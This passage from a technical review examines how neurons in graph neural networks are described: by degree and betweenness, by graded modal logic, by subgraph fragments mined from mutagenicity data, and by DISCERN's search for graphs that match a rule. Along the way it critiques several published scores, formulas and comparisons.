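averaged over the graphs, with whatever threshold gives the best result for that neuron. Suppose a description fits four nodes, the neuron is above its threshold at five, and three nodes are in both sets. The first factor is 3/6. If those three nodes carry 80% of the neuron's activation, the score is 0.4. (The printed formula has a minus sign which, taken literally, would make the search return the worst description. Xuanyuan and colleagues clearly intend the opposite, since they treat 1 as a perfect score.)

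Unlike WRAcc, this score accounts for how strongly a neuron responds, and a perfect score is 1 for every neuron. However, it does not correct for chance. If a neuron is equally active at 90% of nodes in every graph, the description "any node" scores 0.9, whereas WRAcc would give it 0.

In MUTAG, Xuanyuan and colleagues find a neuron that responds to the nitro group and another that responds to carbon rings. At least three neurons roughly detect the nitro group, with slightly different formulas. The basic properties for these molecules don't include rings, so "carbon ring" must be a human interpretation of a formula about atoms and their neighbours.

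The neatest descriptions come from IMDB-Binary, a dataset of graphs whose nodes are actors and whose edges join actors who appeared in the same film. The network classifies each graph as action or romance. Many of its neurons have a perfect score of 1 with descriptions that mention only degree. For example, neuron 21 is active at nodes of degree at most 7 and is a strong sign of action, while neuron 12 is active at nodes of degree at most 5 and is a strong sign of romance.

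Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that the network separates the genres by subtle differences in the size of small communities of actors. That may be right, but the descriptions explain little about how it does so. An actor with five neighbours or fewer activates both neurons and so counts towards both genres. Only actors with six or seven neighbours make a difference. Even that boundary is rough, because the search could choose only odd limits from 1 to 99 and couldn't have returned "at most 6". The network adds up each neuron's values over all nodes before it predicts a genre, so the outcome probably also depends on how strongly the two neurons respond at different degrees, but the descriptions cover only where each neuron is active.

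Xuanyuan and colleagues also trained networks for 1 to 400 passes through the data and measured interpretability as the average score of the last layer's neurons. Longer training generally lowered it. On MUTAG, networks trained for 100 and for 400 passes had the same test accuracy but differed greatly in interpretability. On Reddit-Binary, a set of online discussion threads, accuracy improved over the first 50 passes with little loss of interpretability. After that, interpretability fell sharply while accuracy barely improved. In networks with ten layers, the score also fell from one layer to the next.

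They conclude that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the score only measures how well the best formula in one fixed vocabulary matches a neuron. The experiment doesn't show whether a neuron whose score falls has stopped responding to any coherent pattern or now responds to one that the vocabulary can't express.

### Which properties the network could compute

A network can't use a property it can't compute, however well the property matches its activations. Several third-layer descriptions for BA2 use betweenness, which depends on paths through the whole graph, but a third-layer embedding depends only on nodes within three steps, apart from the degrees of the outermost of those nodes.

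One of these descriptions, with a score of 0.209, requires a betweenness of exactly 0.07608695652173914, which is 21/276. In a graph of 25 nodes, there are 276 pairs of other nodes that a given node could lie between. A cycle node next to the link node lies on the shortest path for exactly 21 of them, because its other neighbor in the cycle must go through it to reach the link node and the 20 nodes of the random part. Another description requires a betweenness between 0.29 and 0.30 and a degree of 3. This matches the cycle's link node, which has a betweenness of 81/276, or 0.293.

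These descriptions identify particular positions in the cycle only because every random part in BA2 has 20 nodes. If the random part had 30 nodes, the node next to the link node would have a betweenness of 31/561, or 0.055, and the description would no longer fit it. But if the extra nodes attach more than three steps away from that node, all three layers still give it the same embedding.

The network can fail to detect triangles, even though a triangle lies within one step of any of its nodes. The reasoning that gave a triangle and a separate five-node cycle identical embeddings also applies to whole graphs. Six nodes that all start from the same vector can be arranged as a hexagon or as two separate triangles. Every node has two neighbours in both arrangements, so all the nodes have the same embedding at every layer, whatever the weights. The totals over the six nodes are also the same,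 so the network must give both graphs the same answer, although one has two triangles and the other has none.

A GCN may be unable to tell two graphs apart even when their nodes are labelled. For example, it can't distinguish one cyclohexane molecule (a ring of six carbons) from a graph containing two cyclopropane molecules (rings of three), because each carbon in both graphs has two carbon and two hydrogen neighbours.

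Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, study message-passing networks, the family of graph networks that includes GCNs and GINs. They prove that for any connected pattern of three or more nodes, there are two graphs that contain the pattern a different number of times but that no such network can tell apart. They count a pattern only where the chosen nodes have no extra edges among them. If extra edges are allowed, these networks can count stars, meaning a centre with some number of neighbours, because the number of stars follows from the degrees.

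Chen and colleagues then trained networks to count triangles in random graphs. They divided the mean squared error by the variance of the true counts, so that always guessing the average would score about 1. The figures below are for the best of five runs.

| Network | Triangles, Erdős–Rényi graphs | Triangles, random regular graphs | Three-neighbour stars, Erdős–Rényi graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.123 | 0.470 | 0.0002 |
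| GCN | 0.678 | 1.82 | 0.436 |

An Erdős–Rényi graph joins each pair of nodes with the same probability, so graphs with more edges tend to have more triangles. A GIN can therefore estimate the triangle count quite well without detecting any triangles. On regular graphs, where all nodes have the same degree, its error is nearly four times as large. The GCN does badly even with stars, probably because dividing by the degrees hides the counts, so the impossibility result doesn't explain all of its errors. Chen and colleagues stress that their theorems concern the worst case and don't predict average performance.

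### A language that fits the network

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) uses a language called graded modal logic to describe which properties are within reach, given that triangles and betweenness are not. Its simplest formulas give a node's label. Larger ones use "not" and "and", or require that at least $N$ neighbours satisfy a formula $\varphi$, written $\Diamond^{\geq N}\varphi$. A formula can reach other nodes only by stepping from neighbour to neighbour, so the language cannot express "some node in the graph is red" or "two of this node's neighbours are neighbours of each other".

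Barceló and colleagues construct a network to compute each formula in the language, with one component for each part of the formula. Suppose a component is 1 at nodes that satisfy $\varphi$ and 0 at all others. Adding up its values over a node's neighbours counts how many of them satisfy $\varphi$. Subtracting $N-1$ and limiting the result to between 0 and 1 then gives 1 exactly when at least $N$ neighbours satisfy $\varphi$. Each step to a neighbour takes one layer, so the network needs as many layers as the formula has nested steps.

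They also prove the converse for first-order properties, which are those that can be stated with "and", "not", "some node" and "every node". If a message-passing network computes such a property, graded modal logic can express it, regardless of how the network combines its vectors. The converse can fail for properties that are not first-order. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives the example of having an even number of neighbours, which a network can compute but graded modal logic cannot express.

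Xuanyuan and colleagues' basic properties all have formulas in this language. For example, "degree 2" is "at least two neighbours and not at least three". Degree is the only one of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' four properties that has a formula. A network could therefore be computing a property built from degrees, but that doesn't guarantee that a description of the network in those terms is true.

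The floor of the house has a description of this kind as well. Going along the floor from one corner to the other, there are two nodes of degree 2 in a row with a node of higher degree at each end. A cycle has four nodes of degree 2 in a row. Let $D_2$ stand for "degree 2" and $D_3$ for "degree 3 or more". A floor node then satisfies

$$D_2 \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 1} D_3 \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 1}\big(D_2 \wedge \Diamond^{\geq 1} D_3\big)$$

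unless the link to the random part is on the floor. No node of a cycle satisfies it. The formula has three nested steps and the network has three layers. One step is certainly not enough for a GCN. If the roof carries the link, the first layer's weighted sum is $1/3 + 1/3 + 1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.955$ at a floor node, and exactly the same at the cycle node next to the link node.

Nobody has shown that the network uses this formula. The formula would also pick out some nodes in the random part, wherever two nodes of degree 2 lie between nodes of higher degree. But unlike the published description, it doesn't refer to triangles, which the network can't detect.

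A GCN may have an even narrower range in practice. Nikolentzos, Chatzianastasis and Vazirgiannis (2023), in *What Do GNNs Actually Learn?*, examined what GCNs encode when all nodes start from the same value. They give a bound under which two nodes can differ at layer $k$ only as far as their weighted numbers of walks of length $k$ differ. A walk is any route along edges, including repeats, and busy nodes along the way reduce its weight. In their third-layer tests on two datasets, differences between embeddings correlated perfectly with differences in these walk totals. They also give an example of two nodes with visibly different surroundings that a GCN can separate at the first layer but not at the second, because both have a walk total of about 0.890. (Their formula has no bias. With biases, the earlier totals can matter as well.)

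"A large weighted number of three-step walks" would thus describe such a feature more faithfully than anything about triangles, but it would be much less helpful to most readers.

### Useful summaries

One defense of using triangles and betweenness is that a description doesn't have to name what the network computes. People say that a thermometer measures temperature, although what moves is a column of liquid. A reader who sees "a floor node of the house" knows at once where the rule holds, and in BA2 that description is nearly always right.

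*Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2024) gives some support for this. The paper uses linear probes, which predict a property from an embedding with a weighted sum. A probe's $R^2$ is 1 if it predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average. In a GIN trained to predict the toxicity of 1,491 drug compounds, $R^2$ for an atom's betweenness is 0.57 at the first layer and stays between 0.49 and 0.59 across all five layers. For degree, it is at least 0.85 at every layer, and for clustering it is never above 0.

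The first layer uses only information about an atom and its neighbours, so it can't have computed betweenness and must contain something that correlates with it in these molecules. Degree is a likely candidate, since an atom with a single bond never lies between two others. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that betweenness is important for predicting toxicity. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that early layers predict some properties of the whole graph, and that the reason is unclear but may be the particular mix of graphs in the dataset.

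Their artificial dataset shows how well such a stand-in can work. Each graph contains a house, a three-by-three grid, or both, and the task is to recognise the graphs with both. The number of four-node cycles is enough to identify them, since a house has one, a grid has four, and the two together have five. A GIN classified every test graph correctly, and a probe on one of its later layers predicted the number of four-node cycles with an $R^2$ of 0.93. But a GIN can't count four-node cycles or triangles in general, so it must have used other quantities instead. If a single edge attaches each pattern to a random part without cycles, for example, the number of edges minus the number of nodes is 1 with a house, 3 with a grid and 5 with both.

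Such a summary is good enough for finding the same nodes in more graphs of the same kind. It is unreliable for other graphs, as the betweenness of 21/276 shows, and readers can't tell from the dataset alone where it will fail. The thermometer comparison is valid only because people know how the liquid responds to heat, and therefore when the reading will be wrong.

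## Describing a feature by subgraphs found in the data

Degree and triangle counts suit BA2, whose nodes have no labels, but they leave out the types of atoms in a molecule, which are the most useful information about it. For three of their molecule datasets, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues therefore describe each activation rule by a small subgraph, such as a nitrogen with two oxygens. They find this subgraph by searching around the nodes where the rule holds.

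### From supporting nodes to a fragment

Suppose a rule belongs to layer 2. The positive examples are then the ego-graphs of radius 2 around each node that satisfies the rule. The radius equals the layer number because a node's embedding at layer 2 depends only on nodes up to two steps away. With a larger radius, the search could return a fragment containing atoms that had no influence on the embedding, while a smaller radius could exclude part of what the rule depends on.

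The negative examples are less clearly defined. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe them as whole graphs in which no node satisfies the rule, but the formula just after that description divides up nodes instead, which would make the negatives the ego-graphs of all nodes that don't satisfy the rule. The group's 2022 paper, which calls the same search DISC-GSPAN, uses ego-graphs for both positive and negative examples.

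The choice of negative examples affects how well a fragment appears to fit the rule. For example, a layer-2 rule might hold at the nitrogen of every nitro group and nowhere else. The radius-2 ego-graphs of the two oxygens and the neighbouring carbon also contain the whole nitro group. If those three count as negatives, the fragment "nitrogen with two oxygens" occurs in three negative examples for every positive one, even though it is the right description. Using whole molecules without a supporting atom avoids this, but the negatives are then usually much larger than the positives. The positive example from nitrobenzene has six atoms, while the average molecule in Mutagen has 30, so a common fragment has many more chances to turn up in a negative.

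The search adapts gSpan, an algorithm that Yan and Han published in 2002 for listing every subgraph that occurs in at least a minimum number of graphs. gSpan starts from single edges and adds one edge at a time. It gives each subgraph a standard code so that it can recognise one it has already built in a different order. Adding an edge can't increase the number of graphs a subgraph occurs in, so once a subgraph falls below the minimum, gSpan drops it and every larger subgraph that could be built from it. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues set the minimum at ten and keep the subgraph with the highest WRAcc, the score they also use for node properties.

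WRAcc can rise as a fragment grows, unlike the number of matches. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative examples, and "nitrogen next to oxygen" occurs in 90 of the positives and 60 of the negatives. This fragment scores 0.075. Adding a second oxygen might leave 85 positives and 5 negatives, for a score of 0.2. A search that dropped the first fragment for its low score would never reach the second. To drop a fragment safely, the search needs an upper bound on the score of every larger fragment that contains it.

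Growing a fragment never adds matches, which gives a simple bound on the score of any larger fragment. At best, a larger fragment would keep all 90 positives and lose all 60 negatives, which would score 0.225. If the search has already found a fragment that scores 0.23, it can stop growing this one. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use a looser bound, the lower of two limits. In this example the limits are 0.375 and 0.425, so the bound is 0.375, although no fragment could score above 0.25. The looser bound makes the search slower but doesn't change the result.

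### Toxic fragments in Mutagen

Several of the fragments for Mutagen are parts of toxicophores that chemists already knew.

| Fragment | Toxicophore it belongs to | Missing from the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen with two hydrogens | Aromatic amine | The carbon ring |
| Nitrogen with two oxygens | Aromatic nitro group | The carbon ring |
| Six carbons | Bay region or K-region | The rest of the fused rings |

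In molecules made of several fused carbon rings, a bay region is a hollow in the outline, and a K-region is an exposed bond on the edge that behaves much like a double bond. Enzymes can turn such molecules into compounds that react with DNA.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues show only the better descriptions, which are fragments with a WRAcc above 0.1. They leave out, for example, a carbon with two carbon neighbours and one hydrogen, which was the best fragment for some rules but occurs in 21,100 ego-graphs. For two rules strongly associated with mutagenicity, they report scores of 0.12 for part of a bay or K-region and 0.14 for the amine fragment. They don't give the share of positive examples, so, as with node properties, it is hard to tell how good these scores are.

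The match with known chemistry is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the search could have returned any fragment in the data and wasn't given a list of the toxic ones. The match is good evidence that the set of active neurons depends on whether an atom is in or near one of these groups, or on something that usually accompanies them.

The network can also detect the amine and nitro fragments, though not triangles. "A nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours" is a formula of graded modal logic with a single step, so a message-passing network can compute it. It is less clear whether the network can detect the six carbons. If they form a ring, a GCN can't detect that the ring closes, but it could respond to carbons with three neighbours whose own carbon neighbours also have three. This would distinguish aromatic rings from saturated ones, whose carbons have four neighbours.

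But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kazius derived the twenty-nine specific toxicophores from the same 4,337 molecules that make up the dataset. Nitro groups are common among the mutagens, and INSIDE-GNN searches for rules associated with one class, so it will favour any set of neurons that happens to respond to nitro groups. A useful control, which Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues don't report, would be to repeat the whole procedure on a network trained with shuffled labels and count how many toxicophores still turn up.

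The fragments also leave out much of the chemistry that a good predictor would need. *Bacterial mutagenicity test data* explains that a nitro group on an aromatic ring is a standard warning sign, yet nitrobenzene is not mutagenic, and neither were five of the nine nitrobenzenes in that study. *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data* reports that only 22% of the aromatic amines in a set from the drug company Novartis tested positive. A network that has only learned to spot these groups would wrongly flag many harmless compounds. If it has learned what separates the harmful compounds from the harmless ones, the description "nitrogen with two oxygens" omits what it learned.

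Webb, Hanser and colleagues (2014), in *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*, distinguish the cause of a prediction from the cause of a compound's activity, though they expect the two to be similar if the model is good enough. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* describes a case where they differed. A statistical system predicted that a compound was mutagenic because it shared a fragment with known mutagens. Those mutagens were all furocoumarins, and the shared fragment was not what made them active. A chemist who sees a familiar toxicophore may be less likely to look for this kind of error.

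Finding a fragment near active neurons also doesn't show that the network's prediction depends on it. *Chemistry-intuitive explanation of graph neural networks for molecular property prediction* tests for this dependence more directly by masking parts of a molecule and measuring how the prediction changes. In one compound, the nitro, amino and quinone groups raised the predicted toxicity, and a carboxyl group lowered it.

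### One fragment for several rules

Some fragments appear more than once in the results for Mutagen because they are the best description of several rules. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The network may contain redundant neurons, which would be unsurprising since many methods exist for compressing neural networks. The rules may hold at different atoms of the same fragment, such as the carbon and the nitrogen of a C–N bond. Or the rules may differ in a way that subgraphs can't express. The researchers don't test these explanations, but they could rule out some of them using the activations they have already recorded.

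A sensible first step is to compare where two such rules hold. If they hold at the same atoms in nearly every molecule, the neurons are probably redundant. INSIDE-GNN does little to avoid choosing such pairs, because a rule keeps its full score if it shares no components with the rules already chosen, even if it holds at exactly the same nodes as one of them.

If one rule holds at the nitrogen of an amine and the other at its hydrogens, the rules differ in their centre atom. The miner can't show this difference because it only checks whether the fragment occurs somewhere in the ego-graph, and at layer 2 the ego-graphs of the nitrogen, either hydrogen and the neighbouring carbon all contain the same NH₂. A simple remedy would be to give the centre atom its own label before the search, so that "central nitrogen" and "nitrogen" count as different kinds of atom.

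The centre is worth including in a description. *Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026), for example, reports a feature for this dataset that is specifically the hydrogen atom in an NH₂ group. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues mark the centre in their drawings and note that the graphs different methods produce for one rule do not all have the same centre atom.

Two rules might also hold at the same kind of atom in the same fragment, but in different molecules. One could find out why by running the search again, with the atoms where only the first rule holds as positives and those where only the second holds as negatives. If this shows that one rule holds in nitro groups on rings and the other in nitro groups on chains, then the original search missed a difference that subgraphs can express.

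WRAcc makes such misses likely because it rewards coverage. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, a broad fragment found in 80 positives and 20 negatives scores 0.15, while a more specific one found in 50 positives and no negatives scores 0.125. Two quite different rules can therefore share the same broad fragment as their highest-scoring description. If the second search finds no fragment that separates the rules, but a description with "not" or an exact count does, the description language was too coarse to express the difference.

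The dataset can't prove that neurons are redundant, because two rules could agree on all 4,337 molecules and differ on another. In the first layer, the weights are sometimes enough to prove redundancy. If one component's weights and bias are a positive multiple of another's, the two are active at exactly the same nodes in every possible graph. Deeper layers rarely allow such a simple comparison, so the best test there is to run the network on molecules where the two rules might differ.

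### What a fragment cannot express

Chemists often need to say that something is absent from a molecule, which a subgraph can't express. For example, the alerts in Derek Nexus, an expert system for predicting toxicity, have exclusions, which are conditions under which an alert doesn't apply. The description "a nitro group, unless there is a carboxyl group nearby" would be easy to read, but no single subgraph expresses it.

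This is a particular problem for rules associated with the non-mutagenic class. Webb and colleagues point out that, for mutagenicity, inactivity can be defined as the absence of mutagenic features. Some groups make a molecule less toxic, and a subgraph can describe those. But if a rule holds wherever an atom has no toxicophore around it, the miner can only return a harmless fragment that is common around such atoms.

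Exact numbers cause similar trouble. A drawing of a nitrogen with two oxygens means "at least two", since it also fits a nitrogen with three. Xuanyuan and colleagues call a concept interpretable if its description alone would let a practitioner predict which nodes of any graph it covers, and they give "nodes that have exactly one neighbour" as an example. That is about as readable as a description can be, but it can't be drawn as a subgraph. (In molecules, hydrogens help a little. Nitrogen usually forms three bonds, so one with two hydrogens has room for only one more neighbour.)

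A subgraph also cannot describe a balance between atoms. Component 1 of the hand-worked layer, for example, responds when oxygen sufficiently outweighs nitrogen. The description "nitrogen with two oxygens" misses the lone carbon–oxygen pair that also activates the component, while "oxygen" wrongly includes the oxygens of the nitro group. Joining several fragments with "or" would cover more cases, but each new arrangement would lengthen the list, even though the actual condition can be written in one line of arithmetic.

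An ordinary subgraph also has to specify the element of every atom in it. Suppose a rule responds to any halogen on a carbon, and its supporting nodes are split equally among chlorine, bromine and iodine. A fragment with carbon and just one of these halogens matches at most a third of the positives, so even if it never matches a negative, it scores only a third of what "carbon with any halogen" would.

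Methods for finding molecular fragments without a neural network had already dealt with this. *Large Scale Mining of Molecular Fragments with Wildcards* (Hofer, Borgelt and Berthold) lets a position in a fragment match more than one kind of atom. *Substructure mining using elaborate chemical representation* (Kazius, Nijssen and colleagues, 2006) arranges the labels in a hierarchy, so that a fragment can name either a particular element or a broader group. Either method could probably be added to DISC-GSPAN, but the search would be much larger.

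Some features may depend only on which atoms are nearby, not on how they are arranged. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs they generate with the help of the network may be too specific for such features, and they suggest a "wild-card label" as a remedy. Mined fragments can also be too specific. If a neuron is active at every nitrogen, a search that starts from single edges can't return "nitrogen" alone. It returns something like "nitrogen next to carbon", and a reader would assume that the carbon matters. A feature like "three oxygens within two steps" can't be drawn as a single fragment, because the oxygens could be in many different positions.

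Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues label the atoms in their graphs but not the bonds, so neither the fragments nor the GCN distinguishes a single bond from a double one. A chemist who sees "aromatic nitro group" next to a drawing of three atoms adds the ring and its bond types, which the drawing doesn't show.

### Fragments or node properties

Anyone who knows some chemistry can understand a drawing of NH₂ immediately, but would need to work out what a betweenness of 0.29 to 0.30 means, even in a graph of 25 nodes. Fragments also stay meaningful in a larger molecule, unlike exact betweenness values.

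Node properties demand less of the data than subgraphs do. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report that DISC-GSPAN fails on BA2 and on Proteins, which has only three kinds of node. They say that too few labels make the extraction impossible, but they don't explain why. The likely reason is that labels keep the search small. Mutagen has 14 kinds of atom, and most combinations of three or four atoms are rare or absent, so gSpan can drop them almost at once. In BA2, all edges look alike, and nearly every small tree occurs in many ego-graphs. The search has to keep growing these trees, although hardly any of them help separate positive examples from negative ones.

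Graph size seems to matter less than the number of node labels. Subgraph search succeeds on DD, which has 90 node labels, even though its graphs are about seven times as large as those in Proteins. It fails on BA2, even though BA2 is the only dataset whose classes were defined by two subgraphs. The search over node properties doesn't have this difficulty, because its table of degrees and triangles has one row per node regardless of the number of labels.

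Checking whether a new graph contains a fragment also takes more work than checking a node's degree, because a program has to try to match the fragment's nodes to the graph's instead of just counting edges. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) notes that this matching is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For a fragment of three to six atoms in a molecule of 30, though, it takes little computation.

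DISC-GSPAN copies its fragments from real molecules, so it never returns an arrangement of atoms that doesn't occur in the dataset. This keeps chemically meaningless fragments out of the results. But it also means that if every carbon–oxygen pair in the dataset belonged to a larger molecule, the search would never try the two-atom graph that showed that the description of component 1 was wrong.

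## Searching for matching graphs by running the network

Mining doesn't run the network, so a fragment can be common around the nodes that satisfy a rule without activating the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of their paper on activation rules and suggest using the model in the search. Their method for doing this, DISCERN, builds small graphs, runs the network on each one and keeps the graph whose embedding best matches the rule. It can also try graphs that don't occur in the dataset.

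### Building a graph edge by edge

DISCERN uses Monte Carlo tree search, which Kamal and colleagues also tried for finding rules. Each point in the search tree is a small graph with a marked centre, and each of its children is the same graph with one more edge. The new edge can join two existing nodes or attach a new one. A new node's label must appear on at least 100 nodes in the dataset, a requirement that 10 of the 14 kinds of atom in Mutagen meet.

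In each round, or epoch, the search goes down the tree to a promising graph and adds random edges until the graph reaches its size limit. It then runs the network, scores the embedding at the centre, and adds the score to the total of every graph along the path. The limits are six nodes, ten edges and, for a rule in layer $\ell$, a reach of $\ell$ steps. At each fork, the search takes the child with the highest value of

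$$\frac{M}{n} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $M$ is the child's total score so far, $n$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favours graphs that have led to good scores, and the second favours those that the search has rarely tried.

The graph can only grow outwards. Once it includes nodes two steps from the centre, for example, the centre can't gain any more neighbours. This rule stops the search from building the same graph in many different orders.

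A search of 5,000 epochs takes 20 to 50 seconds, and the deeper layers take longest. Running the search for all 60 Mutagen rules therefore takes less than an hour, compared with almost 12 hours to find the rules. But 5,000 is a small sample, because ten kinds of atom can form about two million different trees of six atoms, not counting graphs with rings.

### Scoring the match

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues try three measures of how well an embedding matches a rule. Let $a_k$ be 1 if the rule names component $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the component's value at the centre, with anything above 1 reduced to 1. The first two measures are

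$$\text{cosine} = \frac{\sum_k a_k\varepsilon_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \varepsilon_k^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{cross-entropy} = \sum_k a_k \log \varepsilon_k$$

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the named components all have the same value and every other component is zero. Cross-entropy reaches its maximum of 0 when every named component is at least 1, and it falls without limit as any of them approaches zero. The third measure, relative cross-entropy, starts with the rule's cross-entropy and subtracts the highest cross-entropy that the same embedding achieves for any rule in a given set. It is meant to favour graphs that activate this rule and not another.

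The cosine lowers a graph's score for activating components that the rule doesn't name, while cross-entropy ignores them. (Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write that their measures penalise such components, which isn't true of cross-entropy as they print it.)

Suppose a rule for the toy layer names only component 1. Its value is 0.21 at the nitrogen of a nitro group, which gives a cross-entropy of about −1.6, and 0.5 in a lone carbon–oxygen pair, which gives about −0.7. For two oxygens joined to each other, the value is 1 and the cross-entropy is 0, the best possible. The search would therefore end up with a pair of oxygens, although bonds between oxygens are rare in real molecules.

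DISCERN therefore adds a realism score, which is the sum of two averages. The first is taken over the graph's edges and averages the logarithm of the probability that an edge in the dataset joins those two kinds of node. The second is taken over the nodes and averages the logarithm of the probability that a node of that kind has that many neighbours. Since the generated graph may be part of a larger one, a node with few neighbours gets some credit for real nodes of its kind that have more. The total score is

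$$\beta \times \text{match} + (1-\beta)\times\text{realism}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$.

The program can't be computing exactly these formulas. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so with the cosine measure no graph could score more than 0.5, but Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report scores of 1.6 and 1.69 for two such graphs. They also find that graphs become more realistic as $\beta$ increases, whereas in the formula a larger $\beta$ gives realism less weight. Perhaps the code swaps the two weights. Even with both weights at 0.5, match and realism don't count equally, because the measures have very different ranges.

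### Generated graphs against mined fragments

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compare DISCERN with subgraph mining by running the network on each method's best graph and measuring the distance from that graph's embedding to the rule. They treat the rule as a list of 20 numbers, with 1 for every component it names and 0 for the rest. They average the distances over all the rules for each dataset.

| Dataset | DISCERN, cosine | DISCERN, cross-entropy | Mined fragments | Random graphs |
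|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.52 | 4.18 |
| Aids | 3.18 | 3.47 | 3.62 | 4.12 |
| Mutagen | 3.47 | 3.76 | 3.90 | 4.63 |
| BBBP | 3.15 | 3.45 | 3.47 | 4.34 |

With the cosine measure, DISCERN's graphs are 9 to 12% closer to the rules than the mined fragments are. This is to be expected, since DISCERN ran the network 5,000 times per rule to look for a close match, while the miner had no access to the network. The fragments still do surprisingly well, achieving between 53% and 73% of DISCERN's improvement over random graphs.

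With cross-entropy, DISCERN loses at least two thirds of its lead on Aids, Mutagen and BBBP. With the relative measure, its graphs for BBBP, at 3.48, are slightly further away than the mined ones. Much of the lead in the first column therefore probably comes from silencing components that the rule leaves free. Silencing them reduces the distance in that column but does not affect whether a graph satisfies the rule.

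The distance is a poor guide to whether an embedding lies in a rule's region, meaning that every component the rule names is active. The examples below are invented embeddings for a rule that includes six of the 20 components, like the house rule in BA2.

| Embedding | In the region? | Cosine | Cross-entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six named components at 1, others silent | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
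| All 20 components at 1 | Yes | 0.55 | 0 | 3.74 |
| Six named components at 3, others silent | Yes | 1 | 0 | 4.90 |
| Five named components at 1, others silent | No | 0.91 | $-\infty$ | 1 |
| Nothing active | No | Undefined | $-\infty$ | 2.45 |

An embedding that lacks one of the named components can be much closer than one that has them all. The third row is far away only because its activations are strong. (The published distances must include values above 1, because some are greater than $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, the maximum if every value lay between 0 and 1.)

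An embedding with nothing active is $\sqrt{n}$ away from a rule with $n$ components, which is at most 4.47. On BA2, the average distance for DISCERN's graphs is between 4.59 and 4.64, depending on the measure. A graph that activated no neurons would therefore be closer on average than DISCERN's graphs.

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues describe the generated graphs as fully embedded in the rule's region, but they don't report how many of the graphs activate their rule in full. They would only need to check whether every named component is above zero at the centre of each graph. The same check on the mined fragments would give a fairer comparison than the average distance.

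Even then, running a mined fragment on its own is an imperfect test. "A nitrogen with two oxygens" describes part of a molecule, and cutting that part out changes the network's inputs. In the toy layer, component 1 at the nitrogen drops from 0.21 to 0.15 when the carbon is removed. In *GIN-Graph*, Yue, Qu and Gan (2025) observed a stronger effect in a network that classifies graphs by which of four small patterns they contain. The network classified at least 99% of the graphs in each class correctly, but almost none once the pattern was removed. Yet the embeddings of the patterns alone were far from those of the graphs containing them.

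DISCERN generates an example of a graph that matches the rule, but a larger graph that contains this example may not match. For instance, component 1 is active at the carbon of a lone carbon–oxygen pair, but in an amide group that carbon also has a nitrogen neighbour, which makes the component inactive there.

The figures also vary between publications. In the group's earlier conference paper, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues give a distance of 3.82 for mined fragments on BBBP, against 3.47 in the journal version. That change is larger than the gap between mining and DISCERN in the later paper. (The conference paper also has random graphs beating mined fragments on Mutagen, by 4.13 to 4.17, but its random figures for Aids and Mutagen look as if they have been swapped.)

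### Purer than real examples

Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues also compare the generated graphs with real nodes that satisfy the rule. On Mutagen, the cosine score of DISCERN's graph is on average 2.69 times that of the median supporting node in a sample, and 1.66 times that of the best one. If these scores are plain cosines, they can't exceed 1, so for some rules even the best real node in the sample scored at most about 0.6. Real nodes that satisfy a rule evidently activate many other components too, and DISCERN finds graphs that isolate the rule better.

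This makes the generated graphs less typical. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues count the edits needed to turn one graph into another, relative to its size, and record the distance from each graph to the furthest member of a comparison sample. For Mutagen, graphs generated with the cosine measure are on average practically as far from the supporting ego-graphs (0.653) as from random ones (0.66). Cross-entropy does somewhat better, at 0.61 and 0.678. The supporting ego-graphs are 0.419 from random real ones but 0.696 from the cosine graphs. The limit of six nodes probably accounts for part of this.

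Some of the graphs are chemically impossible. For one rule strongly associated with mutagenicity, both cross-entropy measures produced a graph with a hydrogen atom that has two bonds. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that splitting this atom into two hydrogens gives a realistic graph with a similar representation, but they don't report how well the corrected graph matches the rule.

The realism score should have prevented this. If no hydrogen in the dataset has two bonds, the probability is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. Either a few hydrogens in the data do have two bonds, or the program replaces zero with a small number, in which case averaging over six nodes can dilute the penalty. The score also depends only on pairs of neighbours and how many neighbours each atom has, so it doesn't penalise an implausible combination of three or more atoms if each pair is common.

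For another rule, the miner returned an NH₂ group, and the three versions of DISCERN returned part of an amine, ammonia, and a vinylidene group, which consists of two carbons and two hydrogens. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that vinylidene is also known to be toxic. But toxic substances aren't necessarily mutagenic, and the network was trained only to predict mutagenicity.

The vinylidene result suggests that "amine" may be too narrow a description. All of these graphs contain an atom with at least two hydrogen neighbours, and the rule may respond to that whether the atom is nitrogen or carbon. The drawings aren't enough to tell whether it does, since the vinylidene graph might not activate every component of the rule. Running the network on molecules that have such a carbon and no nitrogen would test this alternative.

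### XGNN and the value of realism

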